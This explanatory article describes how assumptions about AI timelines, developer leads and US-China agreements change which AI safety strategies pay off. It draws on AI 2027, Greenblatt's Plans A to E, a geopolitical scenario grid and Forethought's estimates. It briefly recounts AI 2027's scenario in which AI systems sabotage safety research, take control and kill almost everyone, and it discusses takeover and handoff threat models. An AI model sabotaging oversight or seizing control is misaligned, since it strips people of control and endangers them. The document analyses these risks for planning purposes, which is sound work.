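# How assumptions about AI timelines, developer leads and international agreements change which safety strategies matter

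## What it means to judge a safety strategy under an assumed scenario

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, above all a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Some people in the field study how to train AI systems that do what their makers intend, while others draft laws, protect computer files from spies or prepare for treaties. Which of these efforts deserves the next year of someone's career, or the next million dollars, depends a good deal on what happens in the coming years, since a treaty inspector, for example, has little to do if there is no treaty.

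Writers on the subject therefore often assume a scenario first, then ask which safety work would help in it. For example, they might assume that AI systems take over the work of AI research by 2028, that one fairly careful company is a few months ahead of everyone else, and that the United States and China have no agreement. Changing any of these assumptions may change how the work ranks.

### Timelines, takeoff and the other basic terms

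An AI timeline is the time left until AI reaches a stated milestone. People who seem to disagree about dates may have different milestones in mind. The usual one in this literature is the full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do the whole job of an AI company's research staff. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that Forethought describes as rough, defines short timelines as full automation by the end of 2027, medium as by the end of 2035, and long as by the end of 2045. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks full automation is about as likely to come before the end of 2028 as after it, according to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

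Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. It could be short, because AI systems that do research speed up the development of their own successors. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario told in steps of a few months, expresses this speedup as a multiplier on progress in algorithms. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half of progress every week. If human researchers would need five to ten years to reach the point where further improvement stalls, AI systems at a multiplier of 100 would get there in 18 to 37 days. In the scenario, AI goes from roughly matching a research engineer to surpassing humans at every task within a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a pace five times faster or slower plausible, so this could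 take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years, and safety work would look very different at those two extremes.

A lead is how many months or years the top developer or country is ahead of the next one. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain leads the other companies by three to nine months.

AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. In a handoff, people choose to leave further AI development, and its safety, to AI systems they have judged trustworthy. If they judge wrongly, the handoff may turn into a takeover, so much of the argument about time is about how long people need before they can judge well.

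### The families of strategy

Technical alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets a high bar for success, requiring that people build superintelligent agents, avoid the bad forms of takeover, and get the main benefits of superintelligence, including some from those agents.

Safety work inside AI companies includes applying safety research to the models they build and deciding when to slow down. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* lays out a plan for this work at an imaginary responsible developer, "Magma", with the warning that it does not directly apply to governments, non-profits or outside researchers.

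Security against theft mainly protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model, given enough computing power. In the *AI 2027* scenario, stealing one OpenBrain model could speed up China's AI research by nearly half. A company with weak security may therefore have a smaller lead than it thinks.

Domestic regulation binds developers in one country, for instance through rules on testing, disclosure or liability. Verification and diplomacy aim to establish agreements between countries and ways for each side to check the other. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says in its survey of strategies (updated June 2025) that proposals for enforcing such agreements usually rely on control over AI chips and other hardware.

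Training new people for the field covers courses, fellowships and outreach to students. It helps every other family of strategies, but only after the newcomers have learned the work.

### Predictions, conditional claims and recommendations

A prediction is a statement that something will happen, and *AI 2027* is one. Kokotajlo and colleagues give predictive accuracy as their goal and add that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later. They also did not expect every detail to come true. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is valuable even if that story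 is unlikely.

A recommendation is a statement that people should do something. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call to slow the race to superintelligence. The group introduces the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction", but it rests on predictions, including the date of 2030 if the governments do nothing and the judgement that the plan is "plausible enough to aim for". Lawfare, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, mentions that he has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, which he can do without changing his mind about whether they should.

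A conditional claim is a claim about how good a strategy is if a stated scenario holds. For example, Forethought claims that outreach to high-school students is much less valuable if full automation comes by 2027 than if it comes by 2035. A reader who thinks 2027 is absurd can still accept this. Whole plans can also be conditional. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* starts by assuming that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leadership will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of takeover. Its advice is for a world where these assumptions hold, and it leaves open how probable that world is.

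Mistakes come from confusing the three. A reader may mistake a list of assumptions for a forecast, or repeat a risk estimate for one scenario as an overall estimate. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not "under current race conditions", according to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view. An overall probability would also require his estimate of how likely those conditions are to last. Some people deliberately "mix prediction and recommendation", hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to a footnote in *AI 2027* that a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues deny doing this and hope that what they depict does not happen.

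### Adding up the scenarios

To get from conditional claims to a choice, one has to put the probabilities back. Take a set of scenarios that do not overlap and that between them cover every possibility. Write p(w) for the probability of scenario w, and v(s, w) for the good that strategy s does if w comes about. The expected value of the strategy is then the sum, over all the scenarios, of one times the other:

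V(s) = Σ p(w) × v(s, w)

Forethought uses this split for timelines. It calls the second factor leverage, the expected good that a unit of effort does if a scenario holds, and estimates it while leaving the probabilities aside.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team can either do safety work inside the leading company or build tools for verifying an agreement. The last two columns show how much the team's work would lower the chance of AI takeover, in hundredths of a percentage point.

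| Scenario | Probability | Company safety work | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush: no agreement, leader three months ahead | 60% | 2 | 0 |
| Long lead: no agreement, leader two years ahead | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| Deal: the United States and China agree to slow down | 15% | 1 | 12 |
| Expected value | | 2.35 | 2.05 |

Company safety work scores slightly higher than verification tools. If the probability of a deal rises from 15% to 25% and the probability of a rush falls from 60% to 50%, the score for company safety work drops to 2.25 and the score for verification tools rises to 3.25, making verification tools the better choice. The two options score equally when the probability of a deal is about 17%.

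After the change, the rush is still the most likely scenario, at 50%, and verification tools are still worth nothing in it. They are the better choice anyway because they do so much good in a scenario with a 25% chance. Someone who objects to a strategy because its scenario "probably won't happen" therefore also needs to say how likely that scenario is and compare the strategy with what else the team could do.

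One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* takes this reasoning a long way, wanting most of the available energy to go into unlikely futures "in which we get lucky". The commenter calls this playing to our outs, which in card games are the few cards that could still save a losing hand. The sum can support that conclusion, but it doesn't always. In the invented example, verification tools would have come out well behind if the chance of a deal were 10%.

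So far we have assumed that the team's work doesn't change the probabilities of the scenarios. But diplomacy and public campaigning aim to make a better scenario more likely. The total risk of takeover is the sum of each scenario's probability times the risk in that scenario, so one can lower it by reducing the risk within a scenario or by shifting probability to a safer one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk is 50% in the rush and 10% under the deal. Shifting a tenth of a percentage point of probability from the rush to the deal then lowers the total risk by 0.04 percentage points, or 4 in the table's units, which is more than either strategy in the table achieves. It is hard to know whether a given campaign can shift the probabilities even that much.

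Following the formula literally would also put everyone on the highest-scoring strategy, even though the tenth team on a problem usually adds less than the first did, and a good diplomat may make a poor machine-learning engineer. BlueDot recommends spreading effort over several strategies for reasons like these and as insurance against forecasting errors. That seems right for the field as a whole, but a person choosing one job still has to pick a strategy.

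### Why timelines, leads and agreements

Writers often build scenarios around AI timelines, developer leads and international agreements because these three largely determine how much time there is for safety work and who can use it.

The timeline sets how long people have before AI automates AI research, and so whether slow work such as training students will produce results in time. After that point, the leading developer can gain more time by slowing down, but only until its rivals use up its lead. An agreement allows a longer delay because the rivals slow down too. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) allows about ten years for the scenario with strong international cooperation and two to nine months for the one in which a leading company has only its own lead to use.

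A developer that is far ahead can act on its safety team's findings without asking anyone, and outside researchers then matter mainly if that developer adopts their work. When several developers are level, a safety technique that only one of them uses doesn't make the others less dangerous. The timeline also affects who leads. Forethought expects one of the current American front-runners to reach advanced AI first if timelines are short, and considers China and the United States about equally likely to lead by 2045.

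These three assumptions therefore depend on each other, so it would be a mistake to guess a probability for each and multiply them. Forethought also expects a slower takeoff when timelines are longer, so changing the date changes the rest of the scenario. The formula requires the probability of the whole combination, which shrinks as writers add conditions. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and argues that the plan fails if any of them fails. If eight conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only about 43% of the time.

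## How writers build scenarios for advanced AI

Extra conditions make a scenario less probable, but a scenario with too few doesn't help people plan. Nobody could choose a career based on the prediction that "AI gets better", even though it will almost certainly come true. Much of the work of building a scenario is therefore deciding which conditions to leave out.

Energy companies and climate scientists built scenarios long before writers on AI did. CFG, a European think tank, points to Shell's energy scenarios and to the pathways of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science. Both present several possible futures and combine stories with quantitative models. CFG contrasts them with *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 story about AI, which follows a single future. Writers on advanced AI have since used both approaches.

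### From variables to strategies

A writer could use timelines, leads and agreements as the variables and give each a few values. AI might fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, by the end of 2035, or later. The leader might be a few months or a few years ahead. The United States and China might or might not have an agreement. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The values should be divided where the best strategy is likely to change. A three-year lead might give a company time for research that it couldn't start in three months, but leads of three and four months hardly need separate scenarios.

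The writer can then drop combinations that are too unlikely to analyze. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* points out that treaties typically take many years to put into operation, so a working treaty is unlikely in a world where AI automates AI research by the end of 2027. Dropping the two combinations that contain both would leave ten. An unlikely combination is still worth keeping if it could decide the choice, as the deal did for verification tools in the earlier example.

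After setting the conditions, the writer fills in what the companies and governments would do. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends asking whether the world of the scenario is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken all the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. For example, if two governments sign an agreement in the story, the writer should ask whether either would look for a way out of it. One commenter on the post objected that governments often don't behave like this, and cited American tariffs and export controls as moves driven by ego or whim. The AI Futures Project allows for actors who fail to pursue their interests, through ignorance or poor coordination, but wants the writer to explain why they fail.

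Finally, the writer adds a strategy to the scenario and asks what would change. The AI Futures Project tries this with strict liability, which would make AI developers pay for harm even when they had not been careless. If OpenBrain, in *AI 2027*, is unsure whether its newest system is aligned and its Chinese rival is two months behind, it may lose control of the system by continuing, but it loses the lead by stopping. A liability law passed in 2026 does little to change that choice. The same law might do a lot of good in a scenario where the main danger is people misusing AI, because the courts would still be there to make the company pay.

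Few safety measures are meant to solve the whole problem, so this test can be unfair to modest ones. For a modest measure, the AI Futures Project suggests finding a scenario in which it would matter, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the most likely future to reach it.

### Eight worlds from three questions

A grid is the most orderly way to apply these steps. Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026) presents one for American policymakers. Jake Sullivan was the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government.

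One way to build scenarios is to combine the answers to three questions. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or level off for a long period, with systems that excel at some tasks and struggle at others? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using existing AI and copying later? Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight scenarios.

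| World | Superintelligence in reach? | Catching up | Is China racing? | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Get to superintelligence first, perhaps through a government-led project, and secure it |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Manage a large lead, with room to slow down for safety |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Keep racing while building defences against AI-enabled attacks |
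| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Hold back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research steadily and spread AI through industry and the military |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Work on safety, accountability and sharing the gains |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Get American systems into use abroad before Chinese ones |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the default infrastructure |

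The grid is most useful for following a single policy across its worlds. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman would have Washington tighten export controls on AI chips as far as it can enforce them. In World 3, the controls would be essentially useless if China had developed its own alternative to American computing hardware, but they could still give the United States more time if China was catching up through theft or by training its models to imitate American ones. In World 7, the controls might even do harm by hindering the spread of American systems abroad. Two people who disagree about export controls may therefore disagree only about which world they live in, and Sullivan and Feldman offer the grid partly as a way to find out whether they do.

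Safety strategies also change between scenarios. The only difference between World 1 and World 2 is that China is racing in World 1. In World 2, the United States could slow down on its own and let safety work keep pace. In World 1, slowing down would probably take an agreement with China. Sullivan and Feldman expect such an agreement to be fragile because the two sides distrust each other and would find it hard to verify compliance.

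Sullivan and Feldman keep all eight combinations. They advise policymakers to pick the world they consider most likely as a base case and test each policy against it. They say policymakers should then look for ways to avoid the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even ones that seem unlikely, and prefer policies that work in several worlds or can be reversed later.

None of the three questions is about when superintelligence would arrive or whether people could control it. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control within several of the worlds, and suggest that a later version might distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. But each extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds, so adding one about dates and one about control would raise it from eight to 32, more than most people can keep in mind.

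### Five plans ordered by political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, avoids this growth by arranging his scenarios along one line. His Plans A to E, from October 2025, run from the most political will to the least, where political will means how much cost governments and companies will bear to reduce AI risk. Each step down also leaves less time for safety work. Greenblatt defines them as follows:

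- Plan A requires strong international cooperation. It allows about ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff.
- Plan B relies on the US government to secure a lead of one to three years, which goes to a focused safety effort.
- Plan C relies on the leading AI company to spend its own lead of two to nine months on the problem. It aims for a fast handoff to AI systems, which may be "janky".
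- Plan D has very little support from the company. A small team inside it uses a limited share of the computing power to get research done and to prepare a handoff that is plausibly safe.
- Plan E is for a situation with almost no dedicated safety effort, where the main job is to increase political will.

The ten years in Plan A are more than 13 times as long as the longest lead in Plan C, so a research project that fits comfortably into Plan A could take too long for Plan C. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover rise along the series, from 7% in Plan A to 75% in Plan E.

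The word "plan" covers both a situation and what to do in it, which can be confusing. Plan E describes a situation nobody would recommend as a goal, and the recommended response is to get out of it, while someone working under Plan C takes the company's limited lead more or less as given.

A single scale is easy to remember, and other writers have adopted it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* places its responsible company "in a Plan C scenario" and notes what the company should change if events turn out differently. But some situations don't fit on the scale. A company whose leaders care nothing about safety might be two years ahead thanks to a technical breakthrough. It would have as much time as in Plan B but as little will as in Plan E. The series also doesn't specify a date, although a six-month lead in 2028 would probably come with less mature safety techniques than one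 in 2038.

### One path, written many times

*AI 2027* gives dates for nearly everything. Lifland told Filan, the host of AXRP, that he wrote a first draft in early 2024. The finished scenario came out in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors started from the present and repeatedly asked "what would happen next", writing one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, repeating this many times.

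For 2025 and 2026, the writers mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They consider this part much better grounded than the rest. From 2027 onwards, the AI systems in the story speed up AI research so much that the old trends are no longer a good guide, so the writers had to guess more.

The AI Futures Project ran tabletop exercises to work out how people might behave, with participants playing companies, governments and other actors. About 25 exercises informed the scenario, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. The group's *About Us* page describes the exercise as a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. It starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this date because it is the last point in the story that feels to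 them close to a robust prediction. After it, major governments would start to consider extreme measures. Some games have ended with the government leaving power to the leading company, others with an invasion of Taiwan, and a few with a world war.

The AI Futures Project values these games because each player follows the incentives of one role, which brings the scenarios close to the equilibrium described above. That seems better than having one writer play every side. But a few hours of play by people interested in AI is weak evidence about what a Chinese or American president would do, and the wide range of endings suggests that the outcome depends heavily on who is playing.

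The story splits into two endings when OpenBrain's AI systems show signs of trying to sabotage safety research. China is only a few months behind, and a committee of officials and company staff must decide whether to slow down. If the committee decides to continue, the AI systems end up in control and kill almost everyone. If it slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI, people keep control.

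The writers wrote the race ending without aiming for either outcome. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful future from roughly the same start, which the AI Futures Project found harder because it had to end well. Lifland told Filan that they tried for some time to write a version in which people had more than two or three months to solve alignment, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic. In the published version the short delay is enough, and Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier there than it should. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, is harsher. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* describes "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in this ending. The slowdown ending is therefore a poor argument that a delay of a few months would be enough. The failed drafts may be more informative,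 since they suggest how hard it is to get a longer delay once the race is close.

### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a simpler approach that he called nearcasting. The writer assumes that very powerful AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and asks what people should do. Karnofsky imagined a leading AI company, Magma, that realises it could soon build such a system, and worked through how it might try to make the system safe and when it should deploy it.

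A nearcaster doesn't have to guess what politics or machine learning will look like in 20 years. The method also makes advice easy to check, because readers know the techniques and institutions that the fictional company has to work with. But a nearcast goes out of date as the world changes. Karnofsky proposed the idea a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so anyone using the method now would have to start from different systems, much more money and a far more open race.

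Redwood Research's later plan also uses Magma, and makes the company's only objective to minimize the risk of takeover by AI or by people, even where this requires dangerous actions. The plan sets out goals, ways to reach them, and rules of thumb for dividing limited resources between the goals. Real companies have investors and customers who want other things, so their safety staff would have to adapt this advice to what their leaders will accept.

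### What each method settles

| Method | Case | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Sullivan and Feldman | Three questions, with two possible answers each | Dates, the probability of each world, and changes from one world to another |
| Ordered series | Greenblatt | Political will and the time available for safety work | The date, and situations where will and time don't go together |
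| Year-by-year story | *AI 2027* | Dates, leads, technical progress and the main decisions | How likely other paths are, and which details matter for strategy |
| Nearcast | Karnofsky's Magma | Powerful AI soon, today's techniques and institutions, one leading company | What the company should do, and what would change if AI came later |

The right method depends on the question. Someone asking whether export controls are worth having in general needs several scenarios to compare. A safety team inside a company probably gets more from a story or a nearcast, because it has to decide what to do and in what order. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues for covering the main possibilities before adding detail to any of them. It cites as its best example a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four scenarios and the conditions for a good outcome in each.

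### When the assumptions depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of linked assumptions can lead to large errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that AI automates AI research early. The chance of a treaty in time is 5% if automation comes early and 30% if it comes late. The overall chance of a treaty is then 20%:

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.20

Multiplying the 40% chance of early automation by the 20% overall chance of a treaty would give an 8% chance of both. The correct figure is 2%, because the chance of a treaty is only 5% if automation comes early. Someone who used the 8% figure would overrate any strategy that works only in that combination by a factor of four. The same method would put the chance of late automation with a treaty at 12% instead of 18%.

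The AI Futures Project encountered this link between timelines and treaties while writing its next scenario. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI system that outperformed the best human programmers. But a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and much of that technology did not exist yet. The group added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and this also changed which policies it considered most urgent. A less detailed proposal, with no dates for these steps, could easily have missed the problem.

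An agreement can also change the timeline. Plan A has ten years because governments slow AI down, so a writer who assumes "superintelligence in 2030" needs to say whether that date assumes an agreement. Otherwise two forecasters can seem to disagree only because one of them has included the chance of a slowdown.

Developers' leads also depend on timelines. With longer timelines, China might have time to build its own supply chain for AI chips, and the AI Futures Project wants people to test their plans against that possibility. So someone planning for 2040 shouldn't just move the dates in a story set in 2027 and keep an American company in front.

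Even in Sullivan and Feldman's neat scheme, one world can turn into another. Whether China races depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it expects catching up to be. If the United States reached superintelligence in World 2, they expect that China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight", which would turn World 2 into World 1. American policy can also change which world applies, since export controls make catching up harder. A safety plan that relies on having no serious rival should therefore include what to do if one appears.

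### Vivid details and hidden assumptions

People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic, and the AI Futures Project warns that it can lead scenario writers to overestimate how likely their own scenarios are. A writer who has spent months on one future can picture it much better than the futures they never wrote about.

Lifland recalled giving a probability of only roughly 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in *AI 2027*. The whole story can't be more likely than any one of its details, so by his estimate it has at most that chance of happening exactly as written. He told Filan that the team tried to choose what it thought most likely on the main points, such as misalignment and government involvement, and accepted that many details would be wrong.

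A writer who chooses the most likely event at every step will leave out shocks that are unlikely in any one month but likely over several years. Lifland gives the example of a shock with a 3% chance of happening each month, which has about a 67% chance of happening within three years. He thinks *AI 2027* should perhaps have contained more strange events, although critics would then have had more to attack.

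A wrong detail in a scenario matters only if a strategy depends on it. In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI systems kill people with a biological weapon. A different method would hardly change the advice, because by then the systems already control everything. The theft of OpenBrain's model matters much more, because it explains why China is only a few months behind when the committee votes. Without the theft, the company might have had time for a longer pause. A reader who thinks American companies will protect their models well has reason to expect the committee to choose differently.

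The AI Futures Project concedes that a story doesn't show which of its details are this important or how confident the writer is in each, so it added notes and separate forecasts to *AI 2027*. Lifland told Filan that the team finished much of the work on computing power early and could easily adjust the figures. The forecasts for timelines and takeoff came later, when moving the story to 2028 or doubling the speed of takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting. These later forecasts influenced the spacing of some milestones but mainly explained the team's reasoning, so they aren't independent confirmation of the dates.

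*Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes an exercise in which participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and then discussed it in groups of three. They asked each other questions such as when they would expect superintelligence if the scenario had come true up to a given stage, and how likely they would then consider humanity losing power or a good future. A stage that changes the answers a lot is worth closer study, while the details of a stage that barely changes them probably don't matter much.

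This works only for assumptions that someone has written down, and plans for "winning" an AI race often leave out the most important ones. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* breaks the case for an American race to decisive AI (AI that would let its owner dominate all rivals) into four claims, and notes that people usually debate only one and take the other three for granted. One of the four is that the United States would be better off after such a race than under a strategy that didn't start one. Finishing ahead of China would not prove this, because a race can leave both countries worse off. To test the claim, a writer would also need a scenario in which the United States didn't start the race.

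## How the time remaining changes which work pays off

Safety work takes time to have an effect. A student who starts a course today may need years to become a useful researcher, and someone running for a state legislature may need several elections to reach national office. If AI automates AI research before then, their work will come too late to affect how that happens.

The time between starting a piece of work and its first useful result is its payoff delay. Suppose that a strategy has a delay of d years and then does b units of good every year, until AI systems fully automate AI research T years from now. The good it does in total is

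b × (T − d) if T is longer than d, and zero otherwise.

In this example, with invented figures, safety work inside a company takes six months to have any effect, then does 1 unit of good a year. Training students takes five years to have any effect, then does 4 units a year.

| Time until full automation | Company safety work | Training students |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 years | 8.5 | 16 |
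| 19 years | 18.5 | 56 |

The company work and training do equal good if six and a half years remain. With less time, the company work does more good in total, even though training does four times as much per year once it gets going.

Real delays are less clear-cut. A trainee might take over some routine work within months, and a law might do some good before it takes effect because companies prepare for it. If takeoff lasts several years, work that arrives after full automation could still help. AI tools may also shorten some delays much more than others, since they can speed up a research project but not an election.

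### Delays from months to decades

Work inside AI companies can take effect soonest. A safety team that already has access to a model may be able to change how the company tests or monitors it within months. Plans that use existing techniques are also quick to carry out, because they don't depend on a research breakthrough. Forethought considers detailed plans of this kind most valuable on short timelines.

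National policy usually takes years. Campaigners have to win over voters or officials, legislators have to pass a law, and an agency has to write the rules and enforce them. Rules about hardware can take longer still. Engineers would have to develop safety mechanisms for AI chips, and the new chips would then need several years to make up most of the available computing power. Forethought expects supporting candidates for state or junior national office to do more good on medium and long timelines, when the candidates have time to move up.

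The benefits of training people in AI safety take a long time to arrive, but they can grow. An undergraduate who becomes interested in the field may do their best work many years later, and may recruit others in the meantime. Building an AI safety field in China probably takes a long time too. It is also more useful if timelines are long, because Chinese developers are then more likely to be in the lead.

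How soon a project pays off depends on what kind of project it is and how much of the work is already done. The end of 2027 is about 13 months from late November 2026. In that time, a company could adopt a new monitoring system, but a first-year student would not have graduated. A campaign to pass a national law by then would probably need to have a draft and allies in the legislature already.

### Forethought's estimates

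The timeline changes more than the payoff delay. Forethought compares how much good the same effort would do on its short, medium and long timelines (full automation by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045) and describes a different world for each.

In the short scenario, governments and most industries outside software still make limited use of AI, and no binding international agreement exists. People who work on AI safety have plenty of money from investments in AI companies, but too little time to spend most of it well. By 2035, AI at today's level would have had almost a decade to spread through the economy, bringing both benefits and harms. By 2045, the safety field would have had about twenty more years to improve its strategy and gather resources, though it might have few good ways to use them if the field had become crowded or AI development had moved to China.

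Someone can improve the long-term future by lowering the risk of AI takeover, or by improving the future that people get if they avoid one, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. Forethought calls these takeover impact and trajectory impact:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of that future × probability of avoiding a takeover

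The choice of which timeline to plan for should take into account both how much people could reduce the risk of a takeover and how good the future would be without one. Preventing a takeover does more good if an open society follows than if a dictatorship does. People who argue about this choice mostly discuss how much they could reduce the risk.

Forethought estimates that, if no takeover happens, the future is worth 30 to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55 to 90% more than on long ones. On short timelines, a fast takeoff could give one company or government a decisive strategic advantage (a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals) before others can respond. On long timelines, China is more likely to gain such an advantage, and Forethought considers extreme concentration of power more likely if it does.

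If the future is worth 1.5 times as much on medium timelines as on short ones, lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on medium timelines does as much good as lowering it by 1.5 points on short timelines. If the ratio is 1.3, the same 1-point reduction does as much good as a 1.3-point reduction on short timelines.

### How soft the inputs are

The ratios come from a rough calculation in the appendix to Forethought's note, where two people, Mia and Will, each estimate four probabilities per scenario and multiply them. They assume that almost all the expected value lies in a "near-best" future, and that any of the four failures in the next century would make such a future very unlikely. Each probability is conditional on avoiding a takeover and the failures in the rows above.

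| Probability (Mia / Will) | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and strike deals across different values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
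| Published result | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

For the top row, Mia gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage on short timelines and the United States an 85% chance. Mia puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains that advantage and 22% if the United States does. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it.

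The other rows are less well supported. Mia calls the numbers in all three "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about the last. Mia's probabilities for good enough values are more than three times as high as Will's, but this mostly doesn't affect the final ratios because Mia and Will each compare only their own figures. Will also credits Mia with one of the arguments, so their similar ratios aren't independent results.

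Most of the advantage of medium over short timelines comes from the two most speculative rows. If Mia had used the medium-timeline values in those rows for short timelines too, the advantage would have been 4% instead of about 30%. The published result for long timelines also contains an arithmetic error. Mia's four inputs multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, so the future would be worth about 75% more on medium than on long timelines, not the 93% given in the appendix.

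Mia and Will initially expected longer timelines to have the best futures, mainly because short ones seemed so chaotic. They now think a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank short timelines first. They care more about the general point that the value of the future matters than about their figures, and that seems the right way to read the note. The 30 to 50% figure is useful for working through an example but too weak to base a career decision on.

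### Why researchers and funders get different advice

Takeover impact also depends on how much risk someone can remove, and longer timelines can both raise and lower that amount. They give money and people more time to accumulate. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their time and money, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. Over the eight years between the short and medium scenarios, growth of 10% a year would roughly double its resources, while 25% would multiply them by six. But governments and other funders would also have had more time to act, and the risk is probably lower on longer timelines to begin with, so there would be less of it left to remove.

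Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers would plausibly reduce more risk by focusing on short timelines. They can start immediately, and if timelines are short, there is little time to train anyone else, so their work is in short supply. Forethought finds it plausible that they could achieve the extra 30 to 50% of risk reduction needed to break even.

For funders, by contrast, Forethought suggests focusing on timelines closer to 2035. Even with tens of billions of dollars, funders would struggle to find enough good projects in a year or two, because new organisations have to hire and train people first. On medium timelines, they could raise their spending gradually. A slower takeoff might also give them a long period in which to pay for AI systems that do human-level research. They could run as many copies as they could afford, without recruiting or training each one.

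This advice is about where large amounts of extra money would do the most good, and short-timeline grants can still be worthwhile. For example, a project with a trained team that could start next week and needs only money for salaries would be worth funding even if full automation came in 2027.

For trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively favours long timelines, mostly because people are then more likely to avoid a takeover. As an invented example, suppose a reform would make the future 2% better, and the chance of avoiding a takeover is 50% on short timelines and 80% on long ones. The reform then adds 1% to the expected value of the future on short timelines and 1.6% on long ones.

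That comparison assumes the reform works equally well in both, and Forethought is unsure about this. By 2045, people should understand the problems better, but the safety field would probably have less influence over whoever was building the most advanced AI, particularly if that was a government or a Chinese company. Forethought also says takeover might be less likely on short timelines because today's AI systems learn from human writing, which may make it easier to teach them human values than some later kind of AI.

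### A table from 2022

Simeon Campos and a co-author had already divided AI governance strategies in 2022 by whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before or after 2030.

| More promising if AGI comes before 2030 | More promising if AGI comes after 2030 |
|---|---|
| Promote a security mindset in AI companies (85%) | Build the safety community in general (90%) |
| Target outreach at senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%) | Build a safety community in China (80%) |
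| Be wary of large-scale coordination efforts (80%) | Coordinate with national governments (65%) |
| Work on corporate governance (75%) | |
| Avoid publicizing AGI risk to the general public (60%) | |

The 90% for community building is the confidence that it is more promising after 2030 than before, not the chance that it succeeds. As one critic complained at the time, the figure doesn't measure how much more promising it is. A slight advantage and a tenfold one could both be rated 90%, so the percentages can't be used in an expected-value calculation.

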